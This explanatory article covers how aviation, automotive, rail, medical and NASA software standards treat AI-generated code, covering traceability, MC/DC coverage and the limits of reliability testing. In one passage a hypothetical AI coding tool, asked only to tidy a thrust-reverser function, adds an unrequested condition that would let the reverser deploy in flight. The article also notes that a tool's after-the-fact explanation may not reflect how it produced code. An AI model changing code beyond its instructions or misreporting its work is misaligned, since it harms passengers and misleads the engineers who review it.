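# AI-generated code in safety-critical software: where it is prohibited, and where people must verify and understand it

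## Safety-critical software, how it is approved, and what AI coding tools do

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, serious injury or severe damage. In an aircraft, a program warns the pilots of an approaching stall. On a railway, the interlocking program stops signals and points from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. A program in a car may check that the engine is running at a safe speed, and one in an infusion pump controls how much of a drug a patient receives each hour.

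Software can be safety-critical even if it does not control anything directly. NASA, the US space agency, includes programs that reduce a hazard, limit the damage when something has gone wrong, or detect a dangerous state and correct it. The classification must be based on a hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could go wrong and whom it could hurt, and not on how large or sophisticated the program is.

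Assurance means the planned activities and evidence that justify confidence that software is safe enough for its use. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, explains why assurance is needed in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers can test simple equipment exhaustively, but with complex or closely connected systems they often cannot list every possible state, or the list is too long to test. For such systems the FAA accepts development assurance, in which the maker follows a disciplined process meant to keep errors out of the requirements, design and code. The process gets stricter as the possible harm grows. Approval therefore depends heavily on records of how the software was developed, so it matters who or what wrote the code.

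### From hazard to approval

Approval of an aircraft system starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers judge how the aircraft and the people in it would be affected if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or worked incorrectly. The FAA sorts these "failure conditions" into five classes. A failure condition with no safety effect might inconvenience passengers. A minor one adds slightly to the crew's work, while a major one cuts safety margins significantly and may injure people. A hazardous one could kill or seriously injure a few people, or overload the pilots so much that they can't be relied on to fly accurately. A catastrophic one kills two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

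Failure conditions in more severe classes must be rarer. The FAA's guideline figures allow a major failure condition at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one about once in 10 million and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. No single fault may lead to a catastrophic failure condition. These figures apply to whole systems, and engineers have no good way to calculate such a figure for a program. Code fails because of mistakes in it rather than wear, and it fails again whenever the same circumstances return. The standards therefore assign software a criticality level based on the harm its failure could do, and require more evidence at higher levels.

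DO-178C is the usual standard for airborne software. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, an article in Mobility Engineering Technology by two employees of the toolmaker LDRA, maps the classes onto the standard's levels, from Level A for software that could cause a catastrophic failure condition to Level E for software with no effect on safety. The level determines how many objectives (results the applicant must show) apply to the software. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* puts the number at 71 for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E.

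An examiner then reviews the evidence. Under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on airborne software, the applicant has to satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the records that prove it. The applicant always sends EASA some of those records, including a plan that explains how it intends to comply, and EASA can ask for any of the others.

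All of this depends on the hazard assessment that comes before the software work. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed, level by level, the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, and observed that it rests on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. Even flawless programming will not correct for a danger that the hazard assessment missed.

Other sectors follow much the same sequence with different examiners. At NASA, the project manager classifies the software, and the agency's engineering and assurance authorities must both agree to the classification (NASA, 2022). For its top category of projects, NASA also requires verification by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developers. In industrial automation, manufacturers often use private assessors such as the TÜVs, the German inspection companies, according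 to the consultancy Gofore (2025).

| Standard | Sector | Levels | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Design assurance levels (DAL) A to E | A |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems; the general standard behind several others | Safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 | 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D | D |
| EN 50716 | Rail signalling and on-board software | Basic Integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | 4 |
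| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Classes A to C | C |
| NASA NPR 7150.2D | Spacecraft, NASA aircraft and their ground systems | Classes A to F | A |

Level A is the most demanding grade for aircraft software but the least demanding of the four for car software. NASA's classes, unlike the others, depend on the type of mission and the size of the investment as well as on danger, so NASA decides separately whether each piece of software is safety-critical. Safety-critical software must be in class D or higher.

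Two of these standards have been changing. EN 50716 replaced the rail standards EN 50128 and EN 50657, which companies could still use until 30 October 2026, according to *Bahnanwendungen* (2024) by the Austrian standards body OVE. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* listed 13 November 2026 as the planned closing date for voting on the first part of the third edition.

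### Verification and validation

All these standards use the terms "verification" and "validation", which are easy to confuse. Verification checks that each product of development meets its requirements, while validation checks that the finished product does what its users need. NASA describes the first as having "built it right" and the second as having "built the right thing".

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the German car supplier AUMOVIO, a requirement that a function "shall validate that engine RPM remains within the operational range" of 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute. The function is graded ASIL D, the highest grade for cars. A tester could verify it by entering 799 and 6,001 and checking that each produces an error. To validate it, engineers would have to find out whether 800 to 6,000 is the right range for that engine.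 Code can pass verification and still be dangerous if the requirement is wrong.

Code at AUMOVIO also includes the requirement's identifier in a comment, so a reviewer can go from the line to the requirement and back. This recorded link is called traceability, and without it nobody can show which requirement a line serves.

### Law, accepted means and voluntary standards

RTCA, a US non-profit organisation, publishes DO-178C, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. DO-178C is not a law, and the law itself is much shorter. For large aeroplanes in the United States, section 25.1309 of the federal aviation rules requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and never result from a single failure, but it does not specify how a company should write and check its software.

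Regulators publish accepted means of compliance, which are methods that applicants can use to show they have met the law. In Europe, AMC 20-115D gives DO-178C this status. EASA calls the method "an acceptable means, but not the only means". An applicant may propose an alternative, but it must ensure an equivalent level of software safety and EASA must approve it for the product in question. The FAA takes the same position in its circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), and adds that a company that chooses this method must follow it in all applicable respects.

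A manufacturer that wanted to fly AI-written code that nobody had read would therefore have to persuade the authority that its method was as safe as DO-178C. This would not require a change in the law, but in practice it can be as great a barrier as a legal prohibition.

IEC 61508 is a voluntary standard. Gofore notes that it has no harmonised status under any EU directive, which would let companies use it to show compliance with EU law. Companies still follow it, often because their customers insist. NASA's directive binds the agency's own centres, and contractors only as far as their contracts invoke it.

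### What AI coding tools do

An AI coding tool is a program that uses a large language model to write or change code. The model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and source code. Given a request, it produces a likely continuation piece by piece, which can be a working program. Repeating the same request may produce different code.

The simplest tools complete the line that a programmer is typing. A coding agent puts an AI model in a loop with other software, so that the model can read and edit a project's files, run the compiler and the tests, and use the error messages in its next attempt. The leading agents of late 2026 can take a substantial task from a written request to running, tested code with little human help.

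Makers of safety-critical products already use such tools. Zinovyeva and colleagues built an assistant for C and C++, the usual languages of car software, and nine AUMOVIO developers tried it for two weeks on live production projects. It can generate new code, edit existing code, and verify code against a set of rules. The researchers let developers run the verification themselves, on their own code as well as the model's, because a model is poorly suited to judging whether code it has just written needs a closer look. As in any safety-critical automotive project, someone still has to review each change and trace it to a requirement before it goes into the code.

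The opposite habit is "vibe coding", a term coined by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define it as describing what one wants in ordinary language and accepting the generated code with little or no review. The developer judges the result by running it and asks the model for changes. Wei and colleagues cite a report from Y Combinator, a US investor in start-ups, that a quarter of the companies in its Winter 2025 batch had codebases that were 95% AI-generated. The figure shows how quickly the tools spread, but not how much of that code the founders read. A team that uses an agent for everything but reviews the code carefully is not vibe coding.

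Wei and colleagues judge unguided vibe coding in its present form unsuitable for safety-critical work, because certification requires a traceable record that the code behaves correctly, and vibe coding doesn't produce one even when the code is correct.

### AI that writes code and AI in the product

Much confusion about what the rules allow comes from mixing up AI tools that write ordinary code with AI that is part of the product.

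Suppose an assistant like AUMOVIO's writes the engine-speed function as a few lines of C with two comparisons. An engineer can read those lines, a tester can try the boundary values, and the compiled function, which runs without the language model, will always give the same answer to the same input. By contrast, a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images runs while the car is moving, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. No line in it corresponds to "recognise a child at dusk", so a reviewer has nothing to trace to that requirement.

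Most provisions on "AI" in safety standards concern AI inside the product, as in the pedestrian detector. The publisher of *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook* lists, among the 2026 updates to IEC 61508, a clarified scope for artificial intelligence as a "software technology class", which describes what a product contains. For rail, *Railway Applications* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists a draft amendment to EN 50716 meant to clear up misunderstandings about the standard's provisions on AI and machine learning without changing the fundamental technical requirements.

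A rule that bans neural networks from a train's braking system therefore does not, by itself, prohibit using a language model to draft the system's C code. If a rule allows neural networks in the system, that does not excuse anyone from checking C code that a language model wrote.

*AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026), a paper on systems engineering, calls the worry about language models in regulated industries a category confusion. It argues that engineers in these industries have long used tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, provided that qualified people verify the output within an approved process. That is a fair description of existing practice, but the argument depends on the verification, so it does not cover a company that accepts an assistant's code unread. The assistant's code goes into the aircraft or the car, even though the model itself does not. NASA already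 requires projects to verify and validate automatically generated source code by the same standards and processes as code written by hand.

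## What the standards require to be known about every line of code

DO-178C and IEC 61508 require the maker of safety-critical software to show certain facts about the code. Neither has a rule that someone must understand every line, though people often sum them up that way. At the higher criticality levels, it is hard to show those facts unless someone understands the code. At Level D, the lowest DO-178C level that has any objectives, nobody has to look at the source code.

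DO-178C has six objectives for source code at Levels A and B. The code must comply with the low-level requirements, which describe in detail what each part of the program does, and with the software architecture. It must follow the project's coding standard (MISRA C is a common choice) and trace to the low-level requirements. It must be verifiable, so that nobody has to alter it to test it. It must also be accurate and consistent, which covers a list of problems such as arithmetic overflow, reading a variable before it is set, and running out of memory or time. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) notes that the current edition added several items to that list. Level C has the same objectives except for verifiability.

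All six are facts about the code. Makers usually establish them by reading it, but DO-178C allows other methods. Holloway and Graydon point out that the activities DO-178C describes, such as reviews, are only suggestions, and that an applicant may propose others if the authority agrees. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, tells them to check that an applicant has asked for this approval.

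### From requirements to a running program

Under DO-178C, engineers turn system requirements into a program in several steps and check the output of each step against the one before. One example is a simplified thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If it deploys in flight, it can cause a crash.

The system requirement is that the reverser must not deploy in the air. The software engineers use this to write a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do. Here, the software must permit deployment only when the aircraft is on the ground and either the engine is at idle or a maintenance override is on. Reviewers check that the high-level requirement agrees with the system requirement and doesn't conflict with other requirements.

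The engineers then write low-level requirements, detailed enough that a programmer can code from them without further information. Here the low-level requirement is to set the output to true if `on_ground` is true and at least one of `idle` and `override` is true, and to false otherwise. The programmer writes one line of source code:

`deploy = on_ground AND (idle OR override)`

A compiler translates this line into object code, the instructions that the processor carries out. A linker joins the pieces of object code into an executable program, which testers run to check whether it meets the requirements.

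| Output | What the applicant must show | Usual method | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable | Review and analysis | A to D |
| Low-level requirements | They comply with the high-level requirements, are accurate and consistent, and are traceable | Review and analysis | A to C |
| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements and architecture, follows the coding standard, is traceable, and is accurate and consistent | Review and analysis | A to C |
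| Executable program | It meets the high-level requirements, copes with abnormal inputs, and works on the target computer | Mainly test | A to D |
| Executable program | It meets the low-level requirements and copes with abnormal inputs | Mainly test | A to C |

Rapita Systems describes analysis as the method to use when testing would be inconclusive or too expensive. For example, an engineer might calculate the longest time a function could take to run, because no practical set of tests is certain to include the slowest case.

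Programmers and designers always have to settle details that higher-level requirements leave open. DO-178C treats these decisions as derived requirements. According to the FAA guide, engineers must define each derived high-level requirement, give the reason for it and pass it to the people responsible for the system, including those who assess its safety. Holloway and Graydon's argument for treating correct software as safe software depends on this step, because otherwise a programmer could introduce a new danger that the safety assessors never hear about. When an AI coding tool fills a gap in its instructions with a plausible choice, it has in effect created a derived requirement, which won't reach the safety assessors unless someone notices it and writes it down.

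### How the objectives change with the level

Levels B and C are usually counted as having 69 and 62 objectives, much closer to Level A's 71 than to Level D's 26. The differences between Levels A, B and C agree with Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction. Level B has seven more objectives than Level C: three on whether the requirements and design suit the target computer, three on whether the design and code are verifiable, and one on test coverage. Level A adds a stricter measure of test coverage and an extra check on object code, and requires independent verification for more of the objectives.

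The number of objectives rises by 36 from Level D to Level C. Every objective in the table above that concerns source code or low-level requirements first applies at Level C, so the amount people must know about the code increases most at that step.

Pothon recounts that DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, required applicants to develop source code and a design at Level D but had almost no objectives for checking either. The DO-178C committee resolved this inconsistency by no longer requiring evidence that the code and design exist. This made it easier to use commercial off-the-shelf software, whose vendors often don't supply their source code. EASA also excludes the source code of Level D software from the data that define the approved design.

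The change left another inconsistency, because Level D applicants must still be able to regenerate their software, which is hard to do without source code. The supporting document DO-248C therefore explains that the code may have to exist even though the applicant needn't submit it as evidence. As an exception, when Level D software shares a computer with other software, the applicant must document in detail the mechanism that keeps the programs from interfering with each other.

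An applicant can meet the Level D objectives for an ordinary function without anyone reviewing its source code, whether a person or a tool wrote it. Much Level D software is not safety-critical in the strict sense, though, because its failure has only minor effects.

### Traceability from requirement to line and back

Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a guide by a company that sells requirements software, lists the links an applicant must record. They connect system requirements to high-level requirements, high-level to low-level requirements, and low-level requirements to source code. Test cases must also be linked to the high-level and low-level requirements. An auditor can follow the links forwards to check that engineers have implemented and tested every requirement, and backwards to check that every piece of code has a reason to exist.

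According to the FAA, DO-178C made these links a separate record, but assessors had in practice already checked them in both directions under DO-178B.

A trace link is only a claim that certain code implements a certain requirement. An AI tool can add a requirement's identifier to a comment as easily as it writes the code, and the link will look complete even if the code doesn't meet the requirement. Someone must still check the code against the requirement, which is why compliance with the low-level requirements is a separate objective from traceability.

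The requirements may also have gaps. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C relies on its records being complete, but no objective directly requires an applicant to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete. If the requirements for the thrust reverser don't state what should happen when a sensor fails, the applicant can have perfect links in both directions and still have no answer.

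### Object code at Level A

An engineer who has read every line of source code has not read the object code that the aircraft runs. The compiler that generates the object code may add instructions that correspond to no source line, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) cites an estimate that tests which execute every source code statement might execute 75% or less of the object code statements.

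At Level A, the applicant must find out whether the compiler or other tools have generated code that is not directly traceable to the source code, and verify any such code. DO-178B already included this requirement in its text, but Pothon notes that many people misunderstood it, and DO-178C made it a separate objective. It now covers the linker and any other tool that helps produce the executable program, as well as the compiler.

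DO-178C requires the additional verification to establish that the extra code is correct, but doesn't specify how. The supporting document suggests comparing representative samples of source and object code, so even at the highest level, engineers don't necessarily examine every instruction by hand. The check doesn't apply at Levels B and C, where the applicant relies on the tests of the executable program.

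### Structural coverage

Tests based on requirements can show that a program does what it should, but they are weaker evidence that it does nothing else. If a programmer adds a function that no requirement mentions, the tests may never run it. DO-178B addressed this problem with structural coverage. Engineers run the requirements-based tests and measure which parts of the code were exercised. They must explain any part that was not.

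If the existing tests leave part of the code unexecuted, engineers may not write a test based on that code and record whatever the program does as the right answer. Hayhurst and colleagues stress that coverage is a measure and not a kind of test, and that any additional test must also come from a requirement.

DO-178C uses three measures of increasing strictness:

- **Statement coverage**, for Levels A to C, means that the tests have executed every statement at least once.
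- **Decision coverage**, for Levels A and B, means that every decision has come out both true and false. A decision is a complete logical expression, such as `on_ground AND (idle OR override)`.
- **Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC)**, for Level A only, also requires each condition in a decision to have been both true and false, and to have changed the outcome by itself. A condition is a single part of the expression, such as `idle`.

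Decision coverage and MC/DC also require the tests to use every entry and exit point of the program. At Levels A to C, the tests must also exercise the ways components pass data and control to each other. Mobility Engineering Technology gives the example of one routine that calculates airspeed and another that displays it. Each may work perfectly, but if the display routine runs first, the pilot sees an old value.

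In the thrust reverser, three conditions can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | `on_ground` | `idle` | `override` | `deploy` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `on_ground` and give different results, so `on_ground` affects the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for `idle`, and tests 3 and 4 show it for `override`.

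The weaker measures need fewer tests. Test 1 alone gives statement coverage, because the function has only one statement. Tests 1 and 2 give decision coverage, but the program would pass both even if the programmer had forgotten the engine conditions and written only `deploy = on_ground`.

A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues mention a decision with 36 inputs. Running every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

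Such long decisions are rare. The tutorial includes a count of the logical expressions in Level A software from five airborne systems in 1995. About 81% of the roughly 20,000 expressions had only one condition, so decision coverage and MC/DC require the same tests for them. About 7% had three or more conditions, and two expressions had at least 36.

Full MC/DC doesn't prove that code is correct. Suppose an output should switch on above an altitude of 2,500 feet. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 5,000 instead. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 feet, values a tester would choose by reading the requirement.

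### A condition that nobody asked for

Now suppose that a developer asks an AI coding tool to tidy up the thrust reverser function, and the tool returns this line:

`deploy = (on_ground AND (idle OR override)) OR sensor_invalid`

The software's handling of a faulty sensor is dangerous because it permits the reverser to deploy if the sensor fails in flight. The requirements don't include this handling, although it looks like careful programming.

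If `sensor_invalid` is false in all four tests, the new line gives the right answer every time. The tests have executed the statement, and the decision has come out both true and false, so statement and decision coverage are still complete. Only MC/DC is incomplete, because `sensor_invalid` has never been true and has never changed the outcome. To complete it, a tester would need a fifth test in which `sensor_invalid` is true and the rest of the expression is false, but no requirement gives the expected result for that test.

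At Levels B and C, where MC/DC is not required, the coverage report would show no gap. Traceability might not help either, because the line as a whole implements a real requirement and may carry the right identifier. A reviewer would have to compare the expression with the low-level requirement condition by condition. No objective requires that review at Level D.

Tests with abnormal inputs could also find the error, and DO-178C requires these robustness tests at all four levels. Under the FAA guide, however, these tests must also come from requirements, which should specify how the software responds to abnormal conditions. If the requirements cover a sensor failure, a tester will probably set `sensor_invalid` to true and find the error. Otherwise, writing the robustness tests should expose the omission, but only if someone thinks of the sensor.

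Whether a coverage measure catches a gap also depends on how the tool writes the code. If the tool had left the original line alone and added a new one, `if sensor_invalid then deploy = true`, the tests would never have executed the assignment inside it, and statement coverage would have shown the gap at Level C too. But Hayhurst and colleagues show that splitting a long decision into two shorter ones can hide a gap, because a set of tests can achieve MC/DC for both parts without achieving it for the original decision.

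They also give an example of an ordinary coding mistake. The requirement is `A AND (B XOR C)`, where `XOR` means that exactly one of the two is true, and the programmer types B in place of A. All four of the planned tests still pass. An analyst finds the error only after working out that the tests don't achieve MC/DC for the code as written and going back to the requirement to create the missing test.

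### Closing a gap

When coverage is incomplete, the engineers must find out why. DO-178C recognises four explanations, and each has its own remedy.

The tests may be inadequate. In that case, a requirement covers the code but a test is missing, so a tester writes it. This can't explain `sensor_invalid`, because no requirement covers it.

The AI tool's code may have revealed that the requirements are inadequate because they lack a necessary rule for a failed sensor. In that case, the engineers would write a requirement, record the reason for it, and send it to the safety assessors. The assessors would presumably reject a rule that permits deployment in flight, so the engineers would replace it with a safe one, change the code, and test it.

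The code may be extraneous, meaning it traces to no requirement. The usual remedy is to remove it, but Pothon notes that extraneous source code may stay if the applicant shows that it is absent from the executable program and has procedures to keep it out of later versions. Dead code, which exists because of a mistake and can never run, is one kind of extraneous code. The condition `sensor_invalid` is extraneous but not dead, because it takes effect when a sensor fails.

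Finally, the code may be deactivated, meaning that it has a requirement but the designers don't intend it to run in this product, perhaps because it belongs to another model of the aircraft. Deactivated code can stay if the mechanism that disables it keeps it from affecting the rest of the software. The FAA guide adds that the deactivated code must itself comply with DO-178C. Under the previous edition, some developers had applied the standard only to the mechanism that switched the code off.

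The engineers can't choose between these explanations without knowing what the code does and why it is there. A coverage tool can show that `sensor_invalid` never became true, but not whether the condition was a mistake, a useful idea or code meant for another aircraft. If a colleague wrote the code, the reviewer can ask them. An AI tool can also produce an explanation on request, but it generates that explanation afterward, and the explanation may not reflect what led the tool to produce the line.

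### How close this comes to a duty to understand

At Levels A to C, DO-178C requires the applicant to show that the source code does what the low-level requirements state, that every part of it has a purpose, and that it avoids a list of known programming errors. Someone who checked all of this by reading the code would understand it in most ordinary senses. But the standard doesn't require any one person to understand the whole program, and a team can divide the work among reviewers and analysis tools.

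DO-178C also does not clearly explain what the reading is for. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct why meeting each group of objectives should be enough, and in many places found no reason in the standard or its supporting document. They report that the committee members largely agreed the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the specific reasons, and even less on why an objective applied at one level and not another. In their reconstruction, the direct argument for safety is that the high-level requirements correctly express the system requirements and the executable program meets them. The objectives on source code and low-level requirements support confidence in that argument.

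The objectives are compatible with two views of why source code is reviewed, and the difference matters for AI-written code. If the purpose is to find errors that tests miss, a sufficiently reliable tool might do the job, but if it is to ensure that someone at the company knows how the program works, no tool can take that person's place.

IEC 61508, the industrial standard, comes closer to requiring code that people can understand. *Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog article by the chipmaker Analog Devices, lists the 16 desirable safety properties of software in Part 3 of the standard. One is "simplicity and understandability". Others are freedom from ambiguity, predictability and the ability to be safely modified, all of which are easier to achieve if people can follow the code.

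However, a program can be understandable even if nobody has understood it. IEC 61508 also doesn't have a separate test for each property. Analog Devices explains that the properties should emerge if developers follow the software life cycle process, rather than being designed in one by one. More than 200 life cycle requirements contribute to them. An annex lists suitable techniques, which developers should apply more rigorously at higher safety integrity levels.

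Analog Devices asks whether this will still be possible if AI generates the software, and leaves the question open. The answer depends partly on the kind of evidence. A reviewer can judge whether an AI-written function is simple and clear by reading it, as with any other function. But when confidence in a property comes from people developing the code step by step from a reviewed design, a company that generates the code in one go loses some of that evidence, even if the code is easy to read.

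### Cars and medical devices

The standards for cars and medical devices have a similar structure, but they differ in how much they require at the code level. Jama Software warns that no official table converts the levels of DO-178C into those of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, and that a company needs separate evidence to claim that one is equivalent to the other. Besides the severity of a failure, the ISO 26262 levels depend on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it.

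ISO 26262 rates many methods as "recommended" or "highly recommended" for each level. In the 2018 edition, statement coverage is highly recommended for ASIL A and B, branch coverage (close to decision coverage) for ASIL B to D, and MC/DC only for ASIL D. The standard also lists readability and comprehensibility among the properties that source code design should achieve. As in IEC 61508, these are properties of the code, and a developer could achieve them without any particular person having understood every line. At ASIL A, an informal walk-through of the code with colleagues can replace a formal inspection. ISO 26262 has no safety requirements for code below ASIL A, which needs only the company's ordinary quality management.

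IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is less specific about code. It requires no particular structural coverage for any safety class. For Class C software, whose failure could cause death or serious injury, the manufacturer must document a detailed design for each software unit and verify the unit against criteria that include, where relevant, fault handling, variable initialisation and memory overflows. For Class B, the manufacturer must verify the units but needn't document a detailed design. For Class A software, which can't create an unacceptable risk of harm, the manufacturer must test the software as a whole against its requirements but needn't verify the individual units, so no one has to read the code inside them.

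## Why passing tests is not enough

At Levels A to C, DO-178C requires evidence about the source code as well as tests. Some programmers outside safety-critical work now rely on tests alone. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) discusses Robert C. Martin, author of the programming handbook *Clean Code*, who announced in July 2026 that he no longer read any of the code his AI agents produced. Instead he put it through unit tests, coverage measures, mutation testing (planting errors to see whether the tests notice them) and other checks, and had "very high confidence" in the result. He has since retreated from part of this approach.

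For the most critical software, the argument against relying on tests has four steps:

1. Software that could cause a catastrophe must fail extremely rarely, on the order of once in a billion hours.
2. Tests without a failure can support a failure rate only about as low as one divided by the number of hours tested.
3. Nobody can run realistic tests for billions of hours.
4. Confidence in such software must therefore come partly from other evidence, such as reviews of the code, a controlled development process or a mathematical proof.

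If an AI tool wrote the code and nobody has read it, much of that other evidence is missing.

The billion-hour figure applies to whole systems, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers assess every other risk numerically. They also showed that the figure is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

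### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a program fails at random, at an average rate of *r* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program with rate *r* would get through it with a probability of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*rt*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *t* gives:

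*t* = ln(1/(1 − *C*)) / *r*

At 99% confidence, the numerator is ln 100, or about 4.6. If a failure occurs during the run, the tester needs a longer run or must accept a weaker claim.

| Failure rate to show, per hour | FAA guideline for | Failure-free hours needed | On one computer | On 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | – | 46,000 | 5 years | 2 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | Major failure conditions | 460,000 | 53 years | 19 days |
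| 1 in 10 million | Hazardous failure conditions | 46 million | 5,300 years | 5 years |
| 1 in a billion | Catastrophic failure conditions | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years | 525 years |

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would take over a million years of testing one copy to see the first failure, and 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once.

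They also considered running the tests faster than real time, which helps with slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can try an input every tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. But a flight control system takes ten or more inputs a second, so it has tens of thousands of chances to fail in each hour of flight, and testing it at ten inputs a second saves no time.

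A million copies of the program running in a simulator would get through 4.6 billion hours in a little over six months, but the result would describe the program's reliability only on the inputs that the simulator generates. If some combination of gusts and sensor faults occurs once in ten million flight hours and the simulator never produces it, the billions of hours contain no evidence about it. The test also has to check whether each output was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often makes a test slower than real operation.

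Testing is practical when the target is one failure in 10,000 hours, because ten computers can run the required 46,000 hours in about six months. For an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, testers count demands instead of hours, and 46,000 simulated demands at a minute each take about a month. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate equipment. IEC 61508 recommends this kind of statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, although *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

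### What a clean run leaves out

The formula applies to one fixed version of a program. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the correction could make the program. After a change, testers can regain their earlier confidence only by running the software for a long time again, even if a coding agent made the change in a minute.

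Finding and fixing errors also brings diminishing returns, because testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

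Littlewood and Strigini also made a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and updates it as evidence comes in. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, the observer must practically have believed the program would run that long before the test began. At the highest levels of reliability, nearly all the confidence therefore has to come from sources other than testing.

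### Reviews do not give a number either

The main objection, which Littlewood and Strigini raise themselves, is that reviews and process evidence can't show a failure rate of one in a billion either. If a development method has produced ultra-reliable software in all *n* past projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

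Littlewood and Strigini also thought that the avionics standard of the time, DO-178A, fell far short of the assurance needed. It set no numerical targets for software errors, on the ground that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence, and gave guidance on good practice instead. DO-178C still gives no guidance on software reliability models, for the same reason. Seemann raises a similar objection in more everyday terms, arguing that reading code has never caught every error, so anyone who demands perfection from AI-based development is asking for something human programmers never achieved.

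These points about reviews are correct, but they don't replace the missing hours of testing. At most, they show that nobody knows how reliable the most critical software is, whether a person or an AI wrote it, until it has been in service for a very long time.

Reviewers can also find errors by reading code that tests are likely to miss. Bridges and engines mostly behave continuously, so an engineer who has tested a part under a heavy load can infer how it will behave under a lighter one. But a program can be right at two altitudes and wrong at one between them, and each test checks only one altitude. A reviewer who sees the wrong number in a comparison has found the error whichever altitudes it affects.

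Past experience is also evidence, though it yields no precise figure. Airlines have flown for decades with software that people wrote and checked under DO-178C and its predecessors. But Littlewood and Strigini stress that such a record supports a new product only if the product is very similar to earlier ones, and that nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. A company that lets a model write the code and drops the reviews has changed the process that produced the record. It could build a new record, starting with software whose failure would do little harm, but that would take years, during which the model might change several times.

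Butler and Finelli concluded that the industry must either lower its reliability requirements to a level that tests can confirm or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. The British nuclear limit is an example of lowering the requirement for software. If a simple, separate safety device limits what a program can do, test results can provide much more of the evidence needed to trust it.

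### Why separate versions fail together

Engineers make hardware more reliable by installing several copies of a part, and some have tried a similar approach with programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs while the system runs. This used to be expensive because every version needed its own team, but an AI tool can write dozens of versions in a day.

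Running several versions of a program together could make a system far more reliable if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions, in a system that fails only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion executions, or about once in 100 million hours at one execution a second. A tester could confirm each version's own failure rate in less than two months. But without independence, the chance of a system failure in any hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

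John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran all of them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, but if the failures had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than 200. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and that other researchers confirmed the result.

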